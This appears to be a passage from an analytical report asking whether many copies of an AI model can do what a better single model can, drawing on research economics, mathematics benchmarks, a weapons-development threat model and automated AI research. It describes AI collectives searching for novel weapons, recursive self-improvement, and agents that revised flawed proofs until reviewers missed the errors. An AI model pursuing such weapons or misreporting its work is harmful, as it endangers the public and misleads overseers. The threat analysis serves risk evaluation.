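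### Rarity, dependence and capacity

The idea may be rare, so that each attempt has a small chance $p$ of finding it. If the copies make $n$ attempts a month, they wait $1/(np)$ months on average, so ten times as many copies cut the average wait to a tenth.

It may instead depend on earlier discoveries. Suppose the breakthrough is the last of $m$ discoveries, each attempt has a chance $p$ of finding the next one, and the group needs a time $\tau$ to test and absorb each discovery before it can look for another. The average wait is then

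$$T = m\left(\tau + \frac{1}{np}\right).$$

With five discoveries and a month to absorb each, the group needs at least five months, however many copies it has.

Or the idea may require more than any copy can hold in mind at once. A proof might require seeing how 50 facts fit together when no copy can keep track of more than 20. In that case $p$ is zero, so even a million copies will fail, though one copy of a better model might succeed.

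| Explanation | Effect of more copies | Effect of more time with shared notes | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Shortens the wait in proportion | Allows more attempts | Raises the chance per attempt |
| Dependence | Helps until absorbing discoveries takes most of the time | Lets the group work through the sequence | May absorb discoveries faster or skip some |
| Capacity | None | None, unless someone finds a way to divide the problem | May solve it alone |

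These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a thousand failed attempts look much the same whichever one is true. A group may also be making good progress without anybody noticing, because the first in a series of discoveries can seem unrelated to the goal.

The set of problems that need a greater mind can also change. Very few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper, because written arithmetic breaks the task into small steps. A research problem that seems to need a greater mind may likewise need only a better notation, though inventing that notation could itself be the breakthrough.

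An evaluator could try to tell the explanations apart by changing only the number of copies, the time allowed or the model in each test. This works well if one of the changes produces a solution. If none does, the idea may still be rarer than the evaluator assumed, the sequence may be longer, or the problem may need a better model than any that exists.

### Science as a strong-link problem

Mastroianni's claim that science is a strong-link problem fits the rarity explanation best. In Experimental History, he points out that phlogiston, the plum-pudding model of the atom and phrenology have disappeared, while better theories have survived. He concludes that bad research hardly matters in the long run. Peer review takes scientists a combined total of about 15,000 years of work every year, and he thinks it does harm by keeping out some of the best research along with the worst.

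One of Mastroianni's readers objected that people also use science to answer many small practical questions, and act on the answers. The reader's friend, a doctor, complains that the research supporting the use of some very common drugs is weak, even though there are hundreds of papers about them. A false result can hurt patients long before a better one replaces it. Mastroianni accepts that bad ideas waste resources and that it can take longer than a lifetime to find out which ideas are better.

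Both are probably right about different parts of science. But the objection is more serious for a group of AI copies than Mastroianni's long view suggests. If one copy adds a false result to the shared notes, thousands of others may build on it within hours, and a group with a deadline can't wait for the error to die out.

His claim also depends on differences between scientists. Suppose the quality of a piece of research is the sum of the researcher's talent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck, with a standard deviation of 5. The best result among $n$ people lies about

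$$z_n\sqrt{15^2+5^2}$$

points above the average, where $z_n$ is the expected best of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For a million people, that is about 77 points. A million copies of one model all have the same talent, so only luck separates them, and their best result is about 24 points above their average. Different instructions or tools would add some variety, but probably not as much as there is among a million people.

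But if one model were 53 points better than the average human researcher, every copy would be too, and the best of a million copies would match the best of a million people. Bostrom's MegaEarth needs an enormous population to get its Einsteins, whereas an AI developer could train one exceptional model and copy it. If science is a strong-link problem, that is a reason to expect a great deal from better models and less from running more copies of a mediocre one.

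### Team size, research effort and simultaneous discovery

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the earlier research it had built on, as though it had made that research unnecessary. The score is

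$$D = \frac{a-b}{a+b+c},$$

where $a$ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, $b$ the number that cite both the paper and its references, and $c$ the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 for work that purely develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that purely replaces them.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop recent and popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people in teams of different sizes, so it isn't just that unusual thinkers prefer small teams. Their measure of disruption has weaknesses, though. If a paper has a long list of references, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers its score. Some problems also need a large team from the start.

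Even taken at face value, this evidence concerns how to organise researchers rather than how many to have. Someone with 900,000 AI copies could split them into 300,000 teams of three and keep the teams apart until one had a result.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period studied, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

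Adding researchers kept progress going, but each one contributed much less. This could be because the easy ideas had gone and the remaining ones were rarer, or because researchers had to learn more before they could contribute. Mastroianni, who notes that the US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, blames the way scientists organise their work and rejects the idea that discoveries have become harder to find. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right. They also measure steady improvement rather than single breakthroughs, so they provide little evidence about problems too hard for any of the researchers.

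AI copies could increase research effort very quickly by this standard. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, one year's growth equals about 43 years of doubling every 13 years. That would add a great deal of research effort if the copies were as able as human researchers and didn't have to queue for laboratories, but neither is safe to assume.

Simultaneous discoveries are the best human evidence against the need for a unique genius. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did the theory of natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Suppose that an average of $\mu$ people would make a given discovery at about the same time, independently of one another. Among the discoveries that somebody makes, the share with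 more than one discoverer is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\mu}-\mu e^{-\mu}}{1-e^{-\mu}}.$$

If the number of people who independently make a discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the share of discoveries made by more than one person is 42% when $\mu$ is 1, but only 5% when $\mu$ is 0.1. So if multiple discoveries are common, there must often have been several people in a position to succeed.

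Mathematicians had gone for centuries without calculus before Newton and Leibniz each found it within about a decade, presumably because both could draw on the same recent work. But both were exceptional mathematicians, so although their case shows that the world didn't need Newton in particular, it doesn't show that a thousand ordinary mathematicians could have replaced him. Lists of discoveries also leave out any ideas that nobody was able to have.

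### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game was a small test of a group against one exceptional mind. Garry Kasparov, widely considered the reigning world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each of their moves by vote. Three years earlier, internet voters had lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov. This time, the organisers gave the voters a discussion forum and recruited four young players to recommend moves.

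Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he found the game extremely hard. The World Team surprised him on its tenth move with an idea that nobody had played in a recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, had discovered the move and persuaded another analyst to support it. It won 53% of the vote. Krush also kept a tree of possible continuations, in which she collected other people's suggestions and the flaws they had found. Much stronger players began sending her ideas, and her recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50.

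The voters seem to have contributed little insight. They did well because a few strong players found good moves, Krush's tree kept people from repeating one another's work, and the majority could usually recognise a well-supported recommendation. Fifty thousand copies of an average voter would not have included a player like Krush.

The end of the game shows how much a group can depend on such a person. Later computer analysis found that the position was still a draw after move 50. At move 54, the voters chose the losing move Krush recommended, although another analyst had recommended one that would have drawn. Neither Kasparov nor the World Team fully understood the position at the time. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed her recommendation and a weaker move won the vote, though the game was probably already lost.

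One game is very weak evidence, and this one wasn't a clean test of one strong player against many weaker ones. Kasparov consulted two other players and read the team's public forum, while the team had help from chess computers and a group of Russian grandmasters. Chess is also easier than most research in one respect, since both sides know the rules and can check whether a line of moves works.

### Insights that have to come in sequence

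Nate Soares, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), thinks adding more people can't speed up some research. In his toy model from *a note about differential technological development* (2022), aligning an artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split among separate workers in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that different people can work on at the same time, but each piece takes at least 25 years.

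If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the serial work. Research that brings general AI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares was arguing against alignment work that also speeds up AI, but his model applies to any field that needs a long sequence of insights.

Soares expects the slowest work to be the search for the right concepts. In the worst case, a field may need a new generation who grew up with a half-finished theory, understand it well enough to see what is still confused, and are young enough to invent another way of looking at the problem. He sees this pattern in the history of quantum physics and parts of mathematics. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion prompted by his argument, gives two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's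 simplification of algebraic geometry. By contrast, he thinks a large number of researchers could usefully study the inner workings of one AI system at the same time.

One reply was that all of Soares's slow examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. Engineers can divide their work much more easily, as rapid wartime progress in technology shows. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that an enormous number of engineers can work on it in parallel only after somebody invents a framework to build on. This seems right, and it implies that the number of workers a field can use may change suddenly after one discovery.

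Another commenter argued that Soares's distinction is most useful if someone knows in advance which work is sequential. But people may learn this only from the results of parallel work. Running several approaches at once also raises the chance that one succeeds, even if the successful one takes just as long.

It is unclear how much of Soares's 25 years AI would still need. Human researchers spend years learning a subject and may become attached to the ideas that made their careers. A new AI instance can learn the subject much faster and has no career to protect. If it also thinks 25 times as fast as a person, 25 years of pure thought would take one year. But new instances of the same model have the same habits of thought, so the nearest equivalent to a new generation of researchers is probably a newly trained model.

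The Navier-Stokes problem suggests that a problem people have failed to solve for decades won't necessarily take AI a long time. The problem is whether equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes it as nearly 90 years old and reports that an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution in September 2026, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify it. However, *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint arguing that parts of the written proof don't match the computer-checked formal version, though the preprint doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong.

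The 88 hours also followed decades of human mathematics. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. At the $22.50 per agent-hour that Anthropic's safety project cost, $15 million would pay for about 7,600 agents for the full 88 hours. The result may therefore have come from a large group of copies, a better single model or both.

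### Organising a model or replacing it

Somebody who wants to solve harder problems can organise an existing model better or wait for a better one. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, explains that contributors had to invent problems of the kind a professional would work on or give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or a very gifted graduate student. The organisers added this tier because AI systems had improved much faster than expected on the easier ones.

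Google tested the organising approach in May 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates the project and hands each line of work to another coordinator, which can start further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewing agents check the results, and the system records failed approaches. It solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which most of its agents run on, solved 19% when Epoch AI tested it alone.

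Organisation therefore seems to have helped a great deal, since 19% of 48 is only nine problems. The system also solved three problems that no previously tested AI system had solved. But it differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro in much more than the number of instances. It had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, and some of its agents used Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. On a separate set of problems, the system solved one about tilings by converting it into a logic puzzle that standard software could solve, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to solve it with pure theory.

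Another of the project's cases shows more clearly what the group contributed. The mathematician Semon Rezchikov asked the system about a technical problem from his research. Some agents looked up common methods and pitfalls, then passed the relevant material to Deep Think, which found the proof and its key idea. Rezchikov reported that other AI systems had failed with the same prompt, though nobody ran repeated trials. If the case is typical, a group can help by gathering relevant material for one capable instance, which must still put it together. That would help when the instance lacks information, but not when every instance lacks a necessary ability.

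Zheng and colleagues found that their groups of agents could fail in two ways. Sometimes agents revised a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw, which produced a false consensus. In other cases, the agents never agreed, and repeated revisions made the reasoning worse. The team also notes that mathematical research often can't be planned in advance, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. A coordinator therefore can't divide the steps of a proof among agents until someone has some idea of what those steps are.

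In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, about twice the co-mathematician's score. This fits the view that a better model can achieve more than a well-organised group of copies of an older one, but the comparison is only suggestive. The two systems faced different problem sets, and faulty problems in the original set may have lowered Google's score. The systems also came from different companies, with different tools and budgets, and OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. A fairer test would give both systems the corrected problems and the same amount of computing, and also include a team of Astra agents.

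Tier 4 isn't quite a test of breakthroughs either. Somebody has already posed each question and worked out its answer, so the solver knows the question is worth pursuing. Choosing a good question can be a large part of a discovery.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 come closer to real research, because the problems were open. An unreleased model wrote them, and they are grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, or about one family of results for every 11 problems.

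The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This suggests that the model didn't need a huge number of attempts for most of them, and therefore that its ability mattered more than the number of attempts. But a few results could have used far more computing power than the average, and OpenAI hasn't shown how often the model would solve the same problem again.

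Mathematicians have checked only a small part of the work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the sign error.

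MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. Number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof. A senior mathematician quoted by Information Age found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

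Adding more AI reviewers doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed. A separate checking tool, OSVerify, found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a mistake in each of 11 AI-written preprints that had passed OpenAI's internal review, although their main conclusions survived correction. Here, a different method of checking helped more than another review of the same kind.

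If most of the results hold up, they would be strong evidence that AI can solve problems that had resisted many people, but they wouldn't necessarily contain new insight. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new mathematical ideas in 38 of the families, chosen because their problems were well known. He found some apparently new devices inside the proofs, but no foundational theory on the scale of the great reorganisations of modern mathematics. The proofs repeatedly used established methods in new settings. For example, one manuscript applied a theorem from 1983 to a famous question about groups. As far as Xie's search could tell, experts hadn't connected the two.

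Xie's judgements are provisional, because he used AI to read the manuscripts and did not compile any of the formal proofs. His judgements fit the idea that many breakthroughs are rare combinations of known methods, which a system with broad knowledge can find by trying enough combinations. But a foundational theory usually shows its value over many years, as others build on it, so nobody could reliably have identified one within days of the release.

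It can also be hard to tell how much of an AI result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. According to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. How long those two problems stayed unsolved may have depended partly on when people published the earlier ideas. After that, any system able to combine those ideas might have solved the problems within months.

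Some mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had posed some of the problems in the October release. These were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do some of the work that Tier 4 leaves out, though the new questions aren't necessarily important.

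### New kinds of weapon

Developing a weapon that doesn't yet exist takes a new idea first, which is why Anthropic treats novel chemical and biological weapons separately from known ones. The atomic bomb shows how the importance of having many workers can change once that idea exists. A handful of scientists discovered and explained nuclear fission in 1938 and early 1939, and the American bomb project then employed more than 100,000 people. No number of engineers could have built the bomb before the discovery, but several countries had begun work on one within a few years of it.

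If the missing idea is rare, many copies of a weak model could make a new weapon more likely. They wouldn't have to find any particular weapon, so they could pursue whichever ideas looked most promising. Combining known methods might also be enough, as it apparently was in many of OpenAI's proofs. Pairing 10,000 methods with 10,000 possible uses gives 100 million pairs, so a million copies could consider them all by taking 100 each.

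But they would then have to find the few good ideas among millions of bad ones. Unlike formal proofs, most ideas for weapons would need physical tests, which take time and equipment and may attract attention. A checker that wrongly accepted one idea in a thousand would leave 100,000 false leads from those 100 million pairs. More copies would add more leads without speeding up the laboratory tests. Control over materials and laboratories would therefore still offer some protection against an AI collective with plenty of ideas. That protection is weaker where a computer simulation can replace the test, and a new method of cyberattack may not need a laboratory.

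If the weapon depends on a sequence of discoveries, the copies may not have to make all of them. Other scientists publish their work for ordinary reasons, and a group of copies could read it and wait for the last missing piece. Copies of a model could work out an idea that they couldn't work out when the developer tested it a year earlier, even if the model hadn't changed. A developer that gives its models access to new research would have to repeat its tests as the science advances.

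A weapon beyond the model's capacity is the safest case while the model stays the same. But a better model could abruptly remove that barrier, and the attacker might then need only one instance. Tests with large groups of the old model would have given very little warning of this change. The copies' own research could also produce the better model.

Evaluators could test groups of copies on a harmless discovery that scientists made after the model's training data ended, since asking them to invent a real weapon would be too dangerous. The evaluators would remove the discovery from anything the copies could look up, then vary the number of copies and the time they had. If success rose steadily with the number of copies, the likely explanation would be that each copy had a small chance of making the discovery. If every group failed, the evaluators could give the same problem to a newer model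 that also had no knowledge of the discovery. Even a clear result would apply only to that discovery, so evaluators would need many such tests before using the pattern to predict whether copies could invent a weapon.

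## AI research as the route from a collective to a more capable single system

Copies of a model might never solve a problem themselves but still build a system that can. Bostrom's argument about indirect reach depends on whether they can do this kind of AI research. This research also matters more than any particular weapon or attack, because one better model could remove the limits on many dangerous tasks at once.

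Developers can build an AI system with an ability they lack themselves. The people who made the Go program AlphaGo couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, but their program did in 2016. They designed a training process through which it learned to play at that level. Similarly, AI copies that can't keep 50 facts in mind at once might train a model that can. They would have to be good at improving AI training, which may be a more ordinary skill than the one they lack.

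The copies wouldn't have to work in secret to build a more capable system, because AI companies already use many instances of their current models to develop the next ones. The more capable system could be an ordinary product. Somebody who had stolen a model would find it harder to build one, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a few thousand copies.

### Which stages copies can share

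To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code for it and try it on small models. They put the changes that work into a large training run and evaluate the result. AI copies can help at every stage, but they also have to wait for something at each one.

| Stage | Work that copies can share | What the stage waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Reading papers, proposing changes | Results of earlier experiments |
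| Code | Writing and testing separate parts | Agreement on the design, review |
| Experiments | Setting up and analysing many small tests | Chips, and the running time of each test |
| Training | Preparing data, watching for faults | A long sequence of adjustments to one model |
| Evaluation | Running many separate tests | The finished model, and any long trials |

Training is the most sequential stage because each adjustment to the model's weights starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips can speed up each adjustment, up to a point, but more copies writing code can't.

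Most of the computing power used in AI research and development goes to experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs about 10%. A thousand copies could propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but if the company's chips can run only 50 that week, the other 950 have to wait.

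The copies need chips too, so a company with a fixed supply has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. If research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of chips running copies and the number running experiments, an even split gives the most output. A company that had been giving copies 10% of its chips would then increase its output by two-thirds by giving them half. Companies seem to think they have had too few copies. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though the starting share may have been tiny.

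### Duplicated effort

Economists often describe research with a formula like

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} L^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling $A$ halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which $A$ improves, $L$ is the number of researchers (human or AI), and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects the search for the next improvement.

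Multiplying the number of researchers by $n$ immediately multiplies the pace of progress by $n^\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. $\lambda$ is below 1 when researchers partly repeat one another's work, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

| $\lambda$ | Immediate pace with 100 times the researchers | Time until algorithms are 100 times as efficient |
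|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1.6 years |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 1.2 years |

The last column assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, that the enlarged workforce then stays the same size, and that $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is 1. At the normal pace, the same gain would take 4.2 years. The value of $\lambda$ matters less over a year or two than it does for the immediate jump, because a faster start uses up the easier improvements sooner.

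Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by 6.5 points whenever effective training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. If better algorithms work just like extra computing power, a hundredfold gain would add about 30 points. That is nearly twice the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

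The values of $\lambda$ in the table are assumptions, and past progress can't easily replace them with measurements. When progress is steady, the formula implies that

$$\frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of research effort}} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues take both growth rates to be about a tripling per year, so the ratio is about 1. That ratio doesn't determine $\lambda$, because a ratio of 1 fits both a $\lambda$ of 0.3 with a $\phi$ of 0.7 and a $\lambda$ of 0.7 with a $\phi$ of 0.3. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the same formula and leaves estimating $\lambda$ to future work.

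Even a good estimate of $\lambda$ for people might not apply to copies of one model. Copies are more likely than people to think of the same experiment, which would lower $\lambda$, but they could also check a shared record of every experiment before starting a new one, which would raise it.

An AI company could learn how far extra copies make up for missing chips by varying the supply of both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and note that it would be cheaper to vary AI labour than human labour. A company can easily put ten times as many agents on a project for a week, and it could also vary the chips available for experiments.

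### Whether copies can make up for missing chips

If copies and experiments are good substitutes, a collective with few chips can plan its experiments more carefully and still make progress. If they are close complements, extra copies soon have nothing useful to do. Whitfill and Wu replace $L$ in the research formula with an effort $F$ that combines labour $L$ and research computing power $K$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

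Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development. The table gives the increase in research effort when the computing power for experiments is fixed and both weights are one half.

| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |
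| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the middle case, where $\sigma$ is 1, for technology in general. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of US research spending goes on labour. With that weight, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour raises effort 25-fold, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 the pace of progress rises fivefold.

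Whitfill and Wu also ask when progress would become explosive with a fixed number of chips. They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, so better algorithms allow more copies, and more copies improve the algorithms. This feedback leads to explosive growth when $\phi + \lambda > 1$ if $\sigma$ is above 1, but only when $\phi > 1$ if $\sigma$ is below 1. If $\phi > 1$, however, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

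One estimate of $\sigma$ is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing power per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that copies could replace a great deal of computing power.

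Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of a leading model. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models had grown so fast. This time the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

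Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and on the assumption that every firm's research computing power was always a third of its training computing power. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, but a changing fraction could bias both. Whitfill and Wu concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason, because the assumption determines the number of large experiments that a firm could run. The first isn't robust either, since it fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

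The two estimates differ over whether research needs large experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Computing power would limit research less if the copies were better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* argues that many improvements made after training need few experiments, because they come mainly from clever researchers finding ways to get more out of existing systems.

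There is also evidence that the size of experiments matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Copies restricted to small tests might therefore miss many of the best ideas. In an extreme version,

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

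where $C$ is capability and $T$ is training computing power. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, even a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Control over large clusters of chips would then limit even a very large collective.

### Weak links in research

Extra copies also do little for a stage that only people can carry out. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies this problem for the economy as a whole. It finds that automation has mainly helped by moving work from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines that improve quickly. Task by task, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. But the tasks that remain with people hold back the whole economy, so growth doesn't explode. The numbers are preliminary and come from important sectors of the US economy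 rather than from AI companies.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. By Amdahl's law, most of the speedup therefore comes only when AI does nearly every step of the work.

Copies of the same model can't take over those last tasks if none of them has the necessary ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 1% improvement in technology raises the AI research input from each unit of computing power by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by $\mu$%. Running more copies is like the first effect, a gain in efficiency, so it doesn't change the human share. A better model can reduce that share and make every copy more useful. The paper's mathematical model leaves out any limits from training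 or experimental computing power.

Jones adds that weak links might slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because damaging one link can ruin a whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A collective could therefore do great harm long before it could carry out AI research by itself.

### Agents working on open research questions

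In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of research still need people. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and a separate budget for experiments, and it could hand work to other agents. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result.

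The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed didn't expect this. The agents also proposed hypotheses similar to those the human authors had started with. But the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that might reveal when its data had changed and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed. Other AI instances reviewed the work and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiments.

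More copies might not have fixed this. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so they weren't short of labour. A different set-up using GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Many separate attempts could still help if a few went better, but somebody would have to pick out the good papers. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

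Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. This may be the most important uncertainty for a collective, because copies are already good at improving such scores. For example, AI systems have beaten experts at speeding up the training of small models. Whitfill and Wu mention a more modest case, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

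### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Claude led 26% of that research in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level AL4 on a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works without any human. More than 90% of Anthropic's research had reached at least AL3, at which AI does large pieces of work under close direction.

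Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. The index could have been misleading if people had moved on to new tasks as Claude took over the old ones, but a comparison with tasks from January found no increase in entirely new human work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having Claude help judge its own share of the work, as well as the lack of a standard method.

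Anthropic's September system card nevertheless reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up much of the other work too, but waiting for experiments and human decisions can offset that gain.

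Outsiders can't easily check how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR warns that staff surveys about AI's help are hard to calibrate. METR also thinks Anthropic's report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

METR later got much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

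### Whether progress would sustain itself

A faster pace today doesn't show that AI progress will keep accelerating. Each improvement must make the next one come sooner by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress speeds up even if the company adds no people or chips. It requires

$$r \cdot e \cdot c > 1.$$

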